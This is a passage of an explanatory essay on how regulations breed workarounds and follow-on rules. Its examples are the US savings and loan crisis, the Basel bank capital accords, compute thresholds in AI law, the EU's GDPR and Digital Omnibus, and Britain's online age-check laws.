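Repeal came at a bad time for the thrifts, which had made long-term mortgages at fixed rates and now had to pay depositors more than those mortgages earned. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, gives the example of a $100,000 mortgage at 8 percent that might be worth only $80,000 once market rates had risen. Savings and loans lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982, and 415 of them were insolvent by the end of that year.

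A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent institutions in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but their federal insurer had only $6.3 billion. Many officials hoped that lower interest rates would solve the problem, so regulators let the institutions stay open and relaxed the rules that would have exposed their condition. They lowered the minimum capital, or owners' money, for a savings and loan from 5 to 3 percent of insured deposits, and let it spread some losses over ten years in its accounts. Under these rules, a new institution with $2 million in capital could have $1.3 billion in assets by the end of its first year.

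Deposit insurance made removing the caps dangerous. Savers with insured deposits had no reason to ask how an institution would earn the interest it promised, so even an insolvent one could attract money by offering slightly more than its rivals. Its owners had little left to lose by making risky property loans. If a loan paid off, they kept the profit, and if it failed, the insurer paid the depositors. People had feared much the same danger in 1933, and the caps had limited it by stopping institutions from bidding for deposits.

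In August 1989, Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act. It abolished the insolvent insurer, put the FDIC in charge of a new insurance fund for thrifts, and created the Resolution Trust Corporation to deal with the failed institutions. Curry and Shibut, in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, count 1,043 failures between 1986 and 1995 and put the total cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion.

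Curry and Shibut list the phase-out of Regulation Q as only one of ten causes of the thrift crisis, alongside weak supervision, regional recessions and changes in tax law. Keeping the caps would probably not have saved the thrifts, because depositors were already leaving for money funds, and the thrifts would have had to sell mortgages at a loss to repay them. Giving insolvent thrifts new freedom while the government still guaranteed their deposits did more damage. The 1989 law is good evidence for Ikeda's view that partial deregulation can lead to a crisis and then to new rules.

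### Separating the caps from inflation

Inflation is a rival explanation for the workarounds. The caps existed for three decades without causing much avoidance. Cook and Duffield (1979) report that money funds held only $3 billion to $4 billion until late 1977, when interest rates began to rise and the funds grew rapidly. Kroszner and Strahan (2013) argue that technological, legal and economic shocks led to the removal of the 1930s banking rules.

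But inflation affected large and small deposits alike, and from 1973 only the small ones had caps. Money funds grew by moving savings from the capped side of the market to the uncapped side. Without caps, most savers would have had much less reason to use the funds, even with inflation. The decline in fund assets in 1983, when banks and thrifts could compete freely for these savings, supports this. Assets fell by about $40 billion that year, although market interest rates had also fallen from their peak, which made the funds less attractive.

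Business cheque accounts provide a better test, because the ban on paying interest on them outlasted the high inflation. *Explaining the Life Cycle of Bank-Sponsored Money Market Funds* (Jacewitz, Pogach and colleagues, 2024) examines banking groups that set up money funds for companies and other institutions. These funds let a bank's business customers earn interest without leaving the group. In 1987 these groups ran less than 1 percent of the market for such funds, and about ten years later they ran half. As Kane's theory predicts, the groups that relied most on interest-free deposits were the most likely to set up funds. Each additional percentage point of assets funded by such deposits raised the likelihood by about 5 percent. The level of Treasury bill rates made no detectable difference, which surprised the researchers. A likely reason is that a cap of zero is a burden at almost any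 market rate.

After Congress lifted the ban, banks closed their funds faster than other sponsors did. This evidence is weaker because new international rules were making the funds more expensive for banks around the same time, and Jacewitz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate the two effects.

The lawmakers' stated reasons also point to the caps. In 1979 and 1980 they complained that small savers could not earn the interest rates that large depositors earned, a gap caused by the rules and not just by rising prices. Lobbyists pushed both for and against regulation. The thrifts defended the caps that favoured them, as Mises's followers would expect, but the money fund industry, which Regulation Q had given rise to, lobbied to keep banking rules from applying to its own business.

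The SEC issued its first rule for the funds in 1977, softened it after the industry resisted, and replaced it in 1983. In September 2008 investors withdrew more than $400 billion from funds that held company debt, and the Fed had to make emergency loans. The SEC then let funds charge fees or block withdrawals during a run. When the pandemic began in 2020, the possibility of these restrictions made investors hurry to withdraw, so the SEC largely removed them in 2023. Money funds held $8.2 trillion at the end of 2025, more than fourteen years after the last cap on bank interest ended.

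## Bank capital rules: from 30 pages to hundreds

Workarounds helped end the caps on deposit interest. Banks also found ways around the international capital rules, but the authorities responded for more than twenty years by making those rules longer and more detailed. American regulators are now loosening them.

A bank's capital is the money its owners have at stake, rather than money borrowed from depositors and others. A bank with $100 million of loans, $92 million of deposits and $8 million of capital can lose $8 million and still repay its depositors. Banks usually want less capital than regulators do, because borrowed money is cheaper, partly thanks to deposit insurance.

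### The 1988 accord

In the mid-1980s American regulators required capital equal to a fixed share of a bank's total assets, whatever the assets were. A bank could comply by selling safe, low-paying assets and keeping risky ones, or by issuing guarantees, which did not count as assets. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from rich countries, tried to fix both problems in an accord of 1988, which national regulators then wrote into their own rules. It required capital of at least

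0.08 × (*w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …),

where each *A* is the amount of one class of asset and *w* is that class's risk weight. Bonds of rich countries' governments had a weight of zero, short-term loans to other banks 20 percent, most home mortgages 50 percent and nearly all company loans 100 percent. A $100 company loan therefore needed $8 of capital and a $100 mortgage needed $4.

The weights were coarse, so a loan to a global oil company required as much capital as one to a struggling restaurant chain. Suppose a bank has $100 million of safe company loans and $100 million of risky ones, with the required $16 million of capital. In a bad year it loses 0.5 percent of the safe loans and 5 percent of the risky ones, or $5.5 million, about a third of its capital. The safe loans earn little interest but require $8 million of capital, so the bank sells them and lends the money to other risky companies.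 It still has $200 million of company loans and meets the 8 percent rule, but the same bad year now costs it $10 million, more than 60 percent of its capital.

### How banks used the gaps

David Jones, an economist at the Federal Reserve, described the main techniques in 2000. Banks sold their best loans, as in the example, or bundled loans into securities and kept the part that would take the first losses. They could also arrange for a separate company to make the loans from the start, and guarantee those loans themselves. Jones did not think all of this was harmful, because where the rule required far more capital than a safe loan needed, a workaround let banks keep making such loans.

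In a review for the Basel Committee, Jackson, Furfine and colleagues examined whether the accord had made banks safer. They found that capital ratios had risen at the big banks, but that the largest were making heavy and growing use of workarounds, so the reported ratios overstated the improvement.

Some of the gaps came from one-year cut-offs. A promise to lend for less than a year needed no capital, so banks wrote credit lines that lasted 364 days. Loans of up to a year to foreign banks had the low 20 percent weight, even if the bank was in a country where longer loans had the full weight. The Cato Institute's *International Banking Regulation* argues that this encouraged the short-term lending between banks that contributed to the Asian crisis of 1997–98. Cato is a free-market think tank generally sceptical of such rules, but the accord did create the incentive it describes.

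The best-documented workaround is the conduit, a company that a bank set up to hold loans and securities off its balance sheet. Conduits paid for these assets by selling short-term debt, much of it to the money market funds that had grown up as a way around the interest caps. The bank promised to step in if investors stopped buying the debt. Before 2004, American rules required no capital for most such promises, and afterwards they required only a tenth of what the assets would have needed on the bank's books. If the bank in the example moves its safe loans into a conduit, it needs $0.8 million of capital for them instead of $8 million. The freed $7.2 million supports another $90 million of risky loans, so $16 million of capital now backs $290 million of lending, a ratio of 5.5 percent.

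Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, found that banks had put $1.3 trillion of assets into conduits and that avoiding capital requirements was an important motive. Banks with less capital made more use of guarantees designed to reduce those requirements. In an earlier version of the study, they showed that when investors stopped buying the conduits' debt in 2007, most of the losses stayed with the banks, although securitisation was supposed to spread risk to outside investors.

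Spain and Portugal required as much capital for assets in conduits as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks largely avoided conduits. This suggests that the gap in the rule mattered a great deal, although cheap short-term funding would have made conduits attractive under almost any capital rule.

### Basel II and Basel III

The committee's second accord, in 2004, replaced the coarse classes with finer ones. Smaller banks could use credit ratings. Large banks could, with their supervisors' approval, estimate the risk of each loan themselves and put the estimates into a formula. Under the accord's standard assumptions, a $100 million company loan with an estimated 1 percent chance of default in a year requires about $7.4 million of capital. If the bank lowers its estimate to 0.5 percent, the loan requires about $5.6 million. Halving the estimate cuts the required capital by about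 a quarter, and an outsider can hardly check the estimate, since even a sound model will be wrong about many individual loans.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig later studied German loan records and found that banks using their own models systematically understated risk, more so when they had more to gain. Haldane (2013), in *Self-Regulation's Last Stand?*, showed that the average risk weight at 17 of the world's largest banks fell from roughly 70 percent in the early 1990s to around 40 percent by 2010. Some of this fall reflects a real move into mortgages and government bonds. The fall also began well before Basel II, so banks' own models cannot explain all of it.

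Most American banks were still following the 1988 rules in 2007 and 2008, so Basel II did not cause the American losses of those years. The crisis still led to a third accord in 2010. Basel III required more capital, and more of it as common equity, which absorbs losses most reliably. It also added a leverage ratio, which set a minimum for capital as a share of total assets and commitments, without risk weights, much like the American rule of the 1980s. In 2017 the committee added an output floor, so that a bank's own models could not reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the figure from the standard method.

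Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, counted the pages and the number of separate risk weights:

| Accord | Pages | Risk weights |
|---|---|---|
| Basel I (1988) | 30 | 5 |
| Basel II (2004) | 347 | more than 200,000 |
| Basel III (2010) | 616 | more than 200,000 |

Basel II was more than ten times as long as Basel I and covered more risks, adding a capital requirement for losses from fraud and failed systems. But it let many large banks hold less capital against the same loans.

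Regulators' stated reasons support the view that one accord helped cause the next. *Constraining discretion in bank regulation*, a Bank of England paper by Haldane, lists reducing the incentive for workarounds among the main aims of Basel II and Basel III. This is good evidence for Basel II, because no major banking crisis in the rich countries forced the committee to act. The evidence is weaker for Basel III, because some version of it would probably have followed the 2008 crisis whatever the earlier accords contained. Nearly every country with large banks adopted the accords, so there is no good comparison country without them.

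### Haldane's case for simpler rules

At the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole in 2012, Haldane argued that regulators had responded to complexity in the wrong way. He gave the example of a dog, which catches a frisbee by running so that the frisbee stays at a steady angle in its view, without solving equations of motion. When nobody knows the true probabilities, a simple rule can work better than a model with thousands of estimates. Haldane tested this on about 100 large banks and found that their leverage ratios before the crisis had been better predictors of failure than their risk-weighted ratios.

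Thomas Hoenig, a former president of the Kansas City Fed, thought regulators could never close the loopholes one by one, because bank managers would always hand the rules to specialists who could find more (Kwak, 2012, *Thomas Hoenig Read All of Basel III*). His argument is close to Kane's dialectic of rules and avoidance, except that Hoenig wanted to end the contest with one simple ratio.

But a plain ratio requires the same capital for government bonds as for loans to weak companies, which gives a bank a reason to replace the bonds with the loans. American banks had that incentive in the 1980s, and it was one reason regulators adopted risk weights. Erkki Liikanen, governor of Finland's central bank, raised a similar doubt in the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* (2012), recalling H. L. Mencken's remark about answers that are clear, simple and wrong. He asked whether Haldane meant simple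 rules to replace risk weights or to be used alongside them. Using both would not be simple, he said, but it could make sense.

Basel III used both a leverage ratio and risk-weighted requirements. A bank that keeps adding assets with low risk weights eventually reaches the limit set by the leverage ratio, and a bank that replaces bonds with risky loans reaches the risk-weighted limit. The combination is harder to evade than either rule alone, though Haldane's data on bank failures come from a crisis that predates Basel III. It also adds another set of calculations and another requirement for banks to lobby against.

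### Coffee's cycle

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, has a theory of when these rules grow and shrink, which he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve" (*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, 2012). Investors are numerous and badly organised, while the finance industry is rich and cohesive, so the industry usually gets its way. A crash makes voters angry enough for an ambitious politician to pass a reform. Once the anger fades, regulators implement the reform half-heartedly and legislators gradually weaken it. Rules against system-wide risk are especially weak, because even pension funds and unions may oppose them if they expect less lending and fewer jobs.

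This pattern is nearly the reverse of what Mises predicted, and it fits the years after 2008 fairly well. Coffee (2018) described American policy since 2012 as moving almost entirely towards deregulation, but saw no similar retreat in Europe. In May 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for automatic stricter supervision of banks from $50 billion to $250 billion.

Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion of assets, failed in March 2023. It had bought long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. *Courting Crisis* (Kress, 2026) explains that the bank kept losses out of its reported capital by placing billions of dollars of these bonds in an accounting category for bonds it meant to hold to maturity. At the end of 2022, the losses on those bonds came to about $15 billion, nearly as much as the bank's equity. Depositors noticed and withdrew their money. In its own review,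 the Fed blamed the bank's managers and supervisors as well as the looser regime that followed the 2018 law. The largest banks could also use the accounting category, so the 2018 loosening did not create that loophole.

In July 2023 regulators proposed raising capital requirements by 16 percent for the affected banks and, according to the trade publication Banking Dive, by 19 percent for the biggest. Much of the proposal would have carried out the 2017 Basel agreement, though the timing suggests it was also a response to the failures. The banks opposed it, and in 2024 Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, offered a version with a 9 percent increase for the biggest banks. Neither version took effect.

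Regulators appointed by President Trump rewrote the plan in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) estimates that the new version of the Basel rules alone would raise capital requirements for the largest banks by 1.6 percent. Combined with other changes since 2025, including milder stress tests and a lower leverage ratio, it would reduce them by about 6 percent.

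Barr, still a governor, cast the only vote against the proposals at the Fed. In Barr (2026), *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, he counted more than 20 significant places where they fell below the Basel standard. For example, if a bank's own model calls for $5 million of capital against trading losses and the standard method calls for $10 million, the bank could use the $5 million figure because there is no output floor. If the model calls for $12 million, the bank would need only $10 million, because the proposal makes the standard figure a maximum.

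The Fed finalized the stress-test changes in September 2026 and scheduled a vote on the capital rules for 10 December (Gayed 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

Officials gave a reason that fits Coffee's account. In a Federal Reserve statement (2026), Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, noted that almost two decades had passed since the crisis and said that parts of the regime might need recalibration. But party control is a strong rival explanation. A Democratic president's appointees proposed the 2023 plan, and a Republican president's appointees made the cuts only three years later, a short time for memories of a run of bank failures to fade.

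Capital levels also have not fallen back to where they started. Kress and his co-authors, who oppose the cuts, estimate that the 2026 package would lower the banking system's overall ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets from 13.4 to about 12.9 percent. Before the reforms, the largest banks had ratios in the low single digits. For the level of capital, Higgs's ratchet describes the period better than a sine curve does. One part of the package is stricter than the old rules. In direct response to the 2023 bank failures, banks with between $100 billion and $700 billion of assets would have to count unrealised losses on securities they might sell, though not on the kind of bonds that did Silicon Valley Bank the most damage.

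### Compute thresholds in AI law

Several AI laws use a single threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, much as the 1988 accord used its risk classes. Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which lawmakers cannot easily measure in advance. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26.

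Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that training compute is a bad proxy and getting worse. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by reasoning at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's 10^26 threshold. Training compute does not measure how long a model reasons in use, or what other software a company connects it to.

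It is even unclear which operations count toward the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model on text, 1.5 × 10^25 to improve it by trial and error, and 1 × 10^25 to have another model write practice material. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, just over California's threshold. Without the practice material, it is 9.5 × 10^25, just under. Ball and Ramakrishnan list other unclear cases, such as how to count failed runs that engineers restart from a saved copy. They expect companies to exploit these ambiguities to stay just below the threshold, and regulators to respond with audits. A company could also train a small model to imitate a large one, giving it much of the large model's ability with far less training of its own.

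That would lead to longer definitions, as it did in Basel. But developers have weaker reasons than banks to avoid a threshold. A capital rule costs a bank something on every dollar it lends, and a full requirement on $1.3 trillion of conduit assets could have been as much as $104 billion. A developer that crosses California's threshold has to publish safety plans and report incidents, which costs little compared with a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer that cuts its training short to stay under the threshold may also end up with a worse product, whereas a bank gives up almost nothing when it moves a loan to a conduit. Avoidance would become more attractive if the duties became much heavier, for example through licences or long delays before release.

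Unlike the conduits, the o1 models show that a threshold can lose accuracy because the technology changes, without anyone gaming it. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to build them and would have done so without any bill in California. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who defended compute thresholds in 2024, proposed using them only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, but they can't estimate a model's abilities that early. The threshold can be crude if it is only a first filter, provided that regulators can also examine models below it.

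A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper, so a law can spread to smaller companies without a new vote. Banking has had the same problem with thresholds fixed in dollars. Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller (2026) argued for loosening capital requirements on big banks, saying they had become too strict because they weren't adjusted for economic growth. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would adjust some thresholds automatically. They would also set the surcharge on the largest banks in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, moving up one step would require $1 billion of extra capital instead of $5 billion, so the bank would have less reason to stay just below the next step.

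Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing, and they cite finance as a field where regulating whole firms works well. Spending is probably harder to disguise than the computing used for one model, and only five to ten American companies were at the frontier when they wrote. But banks have also adjusted their figures in response to rules for whole firms. The Fed now wants to calculate parts of the surcharge from averages over the year, because banks have had an incentive to shrink the relevant activities just before the year-end count. A spending threshold for AI would need similar protection, such as counting the combined budgets of companies under common ownership.

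## European privacy law: cookie banners, market concentration and later platform rules

European privacy law is a closer precedent for AI regulation than rent control or banking law. It covers many of the same companies, and it mostly requires them to ask permission, keep records and assess risks rather than cap prices. Economists have measured several of its side effects, and the European Union (EU) has since passed more digital laws. The side effects probably caused fewer of those laws than the order of events suggests.

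### From the cookie rule to the banner

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often containing a number that identifies the visitor. Some cookies keep the site working, for example by storing the contents of a shopping basket. Advertising companies use other cookies to track people from site to site. The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 required sites to tell visitors about cookies and let them refuse. An amendment in 2009 required sites to get consent first, except for cookies that a service strictly needs.

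The 2009 amendment's preamble suggested that people might consent through their browser settings. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, recounts that some browsers soon offered a "Do Not Track" signal, but advertisers ignored it. Websites put up banners instead, and for some years many of these told visitors that continuing to read counted as consent.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) ended that practice. The EU adopted it in 2016 and applied it from 25 May 2018. It gives people rights to see, correct, delete and transfer their data, and it allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. It also requires people to give consent through a clear action. The cookie rule uses the definition of consent in general data protection law, so the modern banner with buttons is a product of both laws.

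The GDPR was itself a follow-on rule, because it replaced a 1995 directive. Its preamble cites the problem that countries had applied the directive in different ways, which resulted from the directive itself. It also cites the growth of data collection, which would have called for a new law anyway.

### Fewer suppliers and a larger share for Google

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside companies that sell a website's advertising space, count its visitors or host its videos. A visitor's browser contacts these suppliers directly, so software can detect them. Throughout 2018 the researchers repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that appeared to be in France. Before the GDPR applied, the average site used 14.5 suppliers. A week afterwards it used about two fewer, a drop of roughly 15 percent. Three-quarters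 of that drop came within two days of the deadline.

Sites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones. The researchers measured this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index,

*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …,

where each *s* is one supplier's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 10,000. The index rose from 146 to 171, or by about 17 percent. These numbers are low partly because the index counts each Google product as a separate supplier. Google's products together accounted for 28.8 percent of all links between sites and suppliers before the deadline and 31.9 percent a week later. Squaring those shares gives about 829 and 1,018, so the index would have been far higher if it had treated Google as one company.

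Sites that used both Google's advertising platform and a rival platform, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. Among suppliers other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell by about 6 percent. Fewer sites used Google's main products after the deadline, but its rivals lost more.

Concentration rose by 19.8 percent on sites with a consent tool and by 16.5 percent on sites without one. Some economists had expected consent requests to favour big companies, because people agree more readily to a name they know, but that would not explain the rise on sites without a consent tool. The websites themselves seem to have preferred large suppliers, perhaps because they thought them better or legally safer.

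By the end of 2018, both the number of suppliers that sites used and market concentration had returned to about their old levels. The main exception was advertising, where sites still used 6.3 percent fewer suppliers than before the GDPR and the market was 6.3 percent more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues trust their first-week results more than these later ones, because the industry was changing quickly and they had no good comparison group of unaffected websites. The use of suppliers had grown by about 6 percent in the year before the GDPR, so a return to the old level may hide a small lasting reduction.

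Weak enforcement may also help explain the rebound. According to the researchers, regulators first penalized websites for their cookie practices in December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million.

### The disputed loss of apps

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found much larger effects on mobile apps. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. The number available fell by about a third around the time the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47 percent.

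Developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed, so the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the number of launches. Using a model of the app market, the researchers estimated that fewer launches would eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by about 32 percent.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the missing apps itself. In December 2017 it announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, lost about a tenth of its apps over the quarters after the GDPR, not much more than before.

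Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policies and rejected them as an explanation because of their timing, but the policies they listed did not include the December 2017 announcement. Some of their other evidence fits either explanation. Among apps that asked for sensitive permissions, 29.7 percent disappeared within a quarter, compared with 15.6 percent of the rest. Either the GDPR or a purge of apps without privacy policies could have caused this difference. Over the following year, 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with between 38 and 50 percent in each of six distant countries, including Japan and India. The researchers suggest that the law had effects far outside Europe, but a worldwide purge by Google would have produced the same pattern.

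The evidence on new apps is better than the evidence on exits, because launches also halved in Apple's store, which Google's purge cannot explain. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had built an app and then decided not to launch it, and one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. The GDPR probably discouraged many new apps, but it may explain only a small part of the exits.

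### What people gained

The benefits for privacy are harder to measure. Apps became less intrusive after 2018, but that trend had begun earlier. Websites shared visitors' data with fewer advertising companies, but the biggest ones accounted for a larger proportion of the sharing. In the first week, concentration rose by 19 percent among suppliers that probably handled personal data and by less than 6 percent among the others.

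Some people have used their new rights. Uber drivers, for example, have requested their data under the GDPR to defend their rights as workers, as the German news site netzpolitik.org notes in its collection *Digitaler Omnibus*. Authorities have also enforced the law more often over time, and by April 2022 they had issued more than a thousand fines totalling over €1.6 billion.

The consent rules have achieved less. Most sites that asked for consent in 2018 offered an "OK" button next to a "More Options" link, and some loaded cookies before the visitor had answered. In June 2026 academics from many European universities wrote in an open letter that the consent system was failing the people it was meant to protect.

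### The origins of the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act of 2022 imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms, such as those of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta. For example, they may not rank their own services above competitors' services. If the GDPR strengthened Google and the EU then passed this act to weaken the company, that would be a clear case of escalation. The timing is at least consistent with this, since the European Commission proposed the act in December 2020, after the GDPR had taken effect.

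The drafters gave a different reason in the act's preamble, where they argued that ordinary competition law works only after the harm has occurred and requires a long investigation of each case. The Commission's experience with Google had shown this. Foundem, a British price comparison site, complained in 2009 that Google was favouring its own shopping service. The Commission opened an investigation in 2010 and fined Google €2.4 billion in June 2017, almost a year before the GDPR applied.

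Several of the act's duties closely follow such cases. The ban on self-preferencing resembles the shopping decision, the rules on preinstalled apps resemble a 2018 decision about Google's Android, and the limits on using sellers' data resemble an investigation of Amazon.

One duty, closer to privacy law, requires gatekeepers to get a user's consent, as the GDPR defines it, before they combine personal data from different services. The preamble says that accumulating large amounts of data makes it harder for rivals to enter the market, but it does not attribute the accumulation to the GDPR. The nearest precedent is a 2019 German competition decision against Facebook, which used the GDPR as a standard for judging how the company treated its users.

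The companies that complained about the platforms were mostly rivals and business customers, which did not depend on the GDPR. The United States has no general federal privacy law, but a Senate committee approved a bill similar to the EU's Digital Markets Act in January 2022. The bill never became law, and Europe may have influenced its sponsors, so the comparison only suggests that such rules can arise without a general privacy law. But the competition cases explain the act well even without the GDPR's side effects. The GDPR influenced the act's consent rules, but the EU would very probably have passed some version of the act without it.

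### A law to repair the GDPR's enforcement

The link is much more direct for a regulation that the EU adopted in November 2025 to speed up cross-border privacy cases. The GDPR leaves enforcement to national authorities. When a case affects several countries, the authority in the country where the company has its main European base leads. For many large technology companies, that is the Irish authority.

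On the day the GDPR took effect, noyb, a group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints against Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Ireland's data protection authority did not announce its decisions on Facebook and Instagram until January 2023, after other countries' authorities had overruled it on important points. In a 2020 survey that Johnson and colleagues cite, 21 of 30 authorities reported having too few staff and too little money and technology.

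In 2022 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, sent the Commission a list of procedures it wanted EU law to harmonise. The Commission proposed the new regulation a year later. The regulation normally limits investigations to 15 months, with up to a year more for complex cases, and applies from April 2027.

Lawmakers were responding to the GDPR's failures, and the authorities that enforce it had asked for the change, so this is strong evidence that one rule caused another. But the new regulation adds hardly any duties for companies that handle data, and instead tries to make authorities enforce the existing ones sooner. Even noyb, which had long complained about delays, criticised the final text as slow and complicated. People who worry that a first AI law will lead to ever broader ones usually have more burdensome rules in mind.

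### Who grew with the law

Public bodies, and companies that monitor people on a large scale, must appoint a data protection officer. This requirement enlarged a profession with its own training courses, certificates and membership body, the International Association of Privacy Professionals. National authorities gained the power to impose large fines.

Companies that sell compliance software did well too. The share of websites in Johnson's sample with a consent tool or similar product rose from 9.5 to 17.1 percent during 2018. Privacy compliance companies were the only kind of supplier that websites used more in the first week, and use of them had more than doubled from a very low level by the end of the year. This small market also became 56 percent more concentrated.

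The GDPR also strengthened campaigners by letting non-profit groups bring complaints on people's behalf. Schrems founded noyb in 2017 with this in mind. His campaign against Facebook had begun in 2011 under the older law, but the GDPR gave it better legal tools and the threat of much larger fines.

### The attempt to loosen the rules

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to ease data and cookie rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Commission presented the package as saving €5 billion by 2029. (Its separate changes to the AI Act have been in force since July 2026, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*.)

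The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not automatically count as personal for a company that could not itself identify the person. It also wanted to confirm that companies may train AI on personal data without consent when they have a "legitimate interest".

The Commission proposed stricter rules for cookies. People would set their preferences in their browser or a similar tool, and websites would have to follow them. News media would be exempt because they depend on advertising. This part of the package resembles Mises's milk story, because it was meant to reduce the "consent fatigue" that the earlier rules had caused.

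Google and advertising lobby groups opposed the browser signal, as did Germany and France, which warned that it could harm European businesses. Their concern has some basis, since research cited by Johnson and colleagues found that advertising prices fall by half when no cookie identifies the visitor. But Dachwitz quotes Schrems as saying that the tracking industry was terrified of letting consumers say no.

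The industry was now defending the banners, although it had little reason to like the consent rules. It had adapted to them, and a binding signal would probably have led more people to refuse consent. Industry resistance had already defeated a similar proposal from the European Parliament in the late 2010s. That proposal was part of a wider reform of the ePrivacy rules, which the Commission abandoned in 2025.

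White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Data Protection Board and the EU's data protection supervisor published a joint opinion against the narrower definition of personal data. Trade unions, consumer groups and civil society organisations also attacked the whole package.

On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a position that would keep the definition of personal data and drop the browser signal. It would add rules on data from which companies have removed names and other direct identifiers. According to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), the Council's text lists six purposes for which cookies need no consent, including measuring advertisements matched only to the page a visitor is reading. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months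 before asking again.

The Council accepted the proposal on AI training but kept people's right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany wanted an assessment of the likely effects first, and thought three months was long enough for sites to wait.

So far, the groups that gained from the GDPR have been better at protecting it than at extending it. They may have helped stop the narrower definition, although several governments had their own objections to it. They could not keep the browser signal in the package, though it was the one part that many of them welcomed.

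The Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and only then can it begin negotiating a final text with the Council. Its members have tabled more than a thousand amendments, which noyb's *Ranking* grades by their effect on privacy. By noyb's count, the centre-right European People's Party proposed 248 that would weaken privacy. In July, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported that industry found the EU's deregulation too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far.

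## Age checks online in Britain: from pornography sites to VPNs and chatbots

Britain's first law on online age checks never took effect, so it had no side effects, whereas the GDPR had years of them before lawmakers tried to repair it. The Digital Economy Act 2017 required commercial pornography sites to check that their visitors were adults. The government postponed the start more than once, the last time because it had failed to notify the European Commission of the technical standards, and dropped the scheme in October 2019.

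Ministers said a broader law on online harms would protect children instead. They had published plans for that law, aimed mainly at social media companies, in April 2019, before they gave up on the age checks. The failure of the 2017 law therefore explains little of what came next. However, some companies had built age-check products for a market that never opened, and four of them went to court over the decision to drop the checks.

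### How the checks work

The broader law became the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. Sites that publish their own pornography have had to check ages since January 2025. Since July 2025, social media and other sites where users post material have also had to check ages if they allow pornography or content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Fines can reach £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

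Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) lists seven methods that can satisfy the law, which do not include ticking a box or typing a date of birth. The most common method is facial age estimation, in which software guesses a person's age from a picture of their face. The guess can be wrong by several years, so Ofcom recommends a "challenge age", like the one British shops use when selling alcohol. If a site sets it at 25, anyone the software judges to be younger than that has to pass a second check, such as matching a passport photo to a live picture. This applies to a 16-year-old who looks 20 and also to a 22-year-old who looks 22. Other methods rely on a bank, a credit card, a mobile network, a digital identity service or records linked to an email address.

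### Where the visitors went

Ofcom counted more than 69 million completed age checks at 32 services in the second half of 2025, compared with 3 million in the first half. But Pornhub lost 31 percent of its unique visitors between July and August 2025, according to early Ofcom figures in The Independent. Ofcom later estimated that daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites had fallen by roughly a third. The real fall may be smaller, because the data leave out people who visited through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

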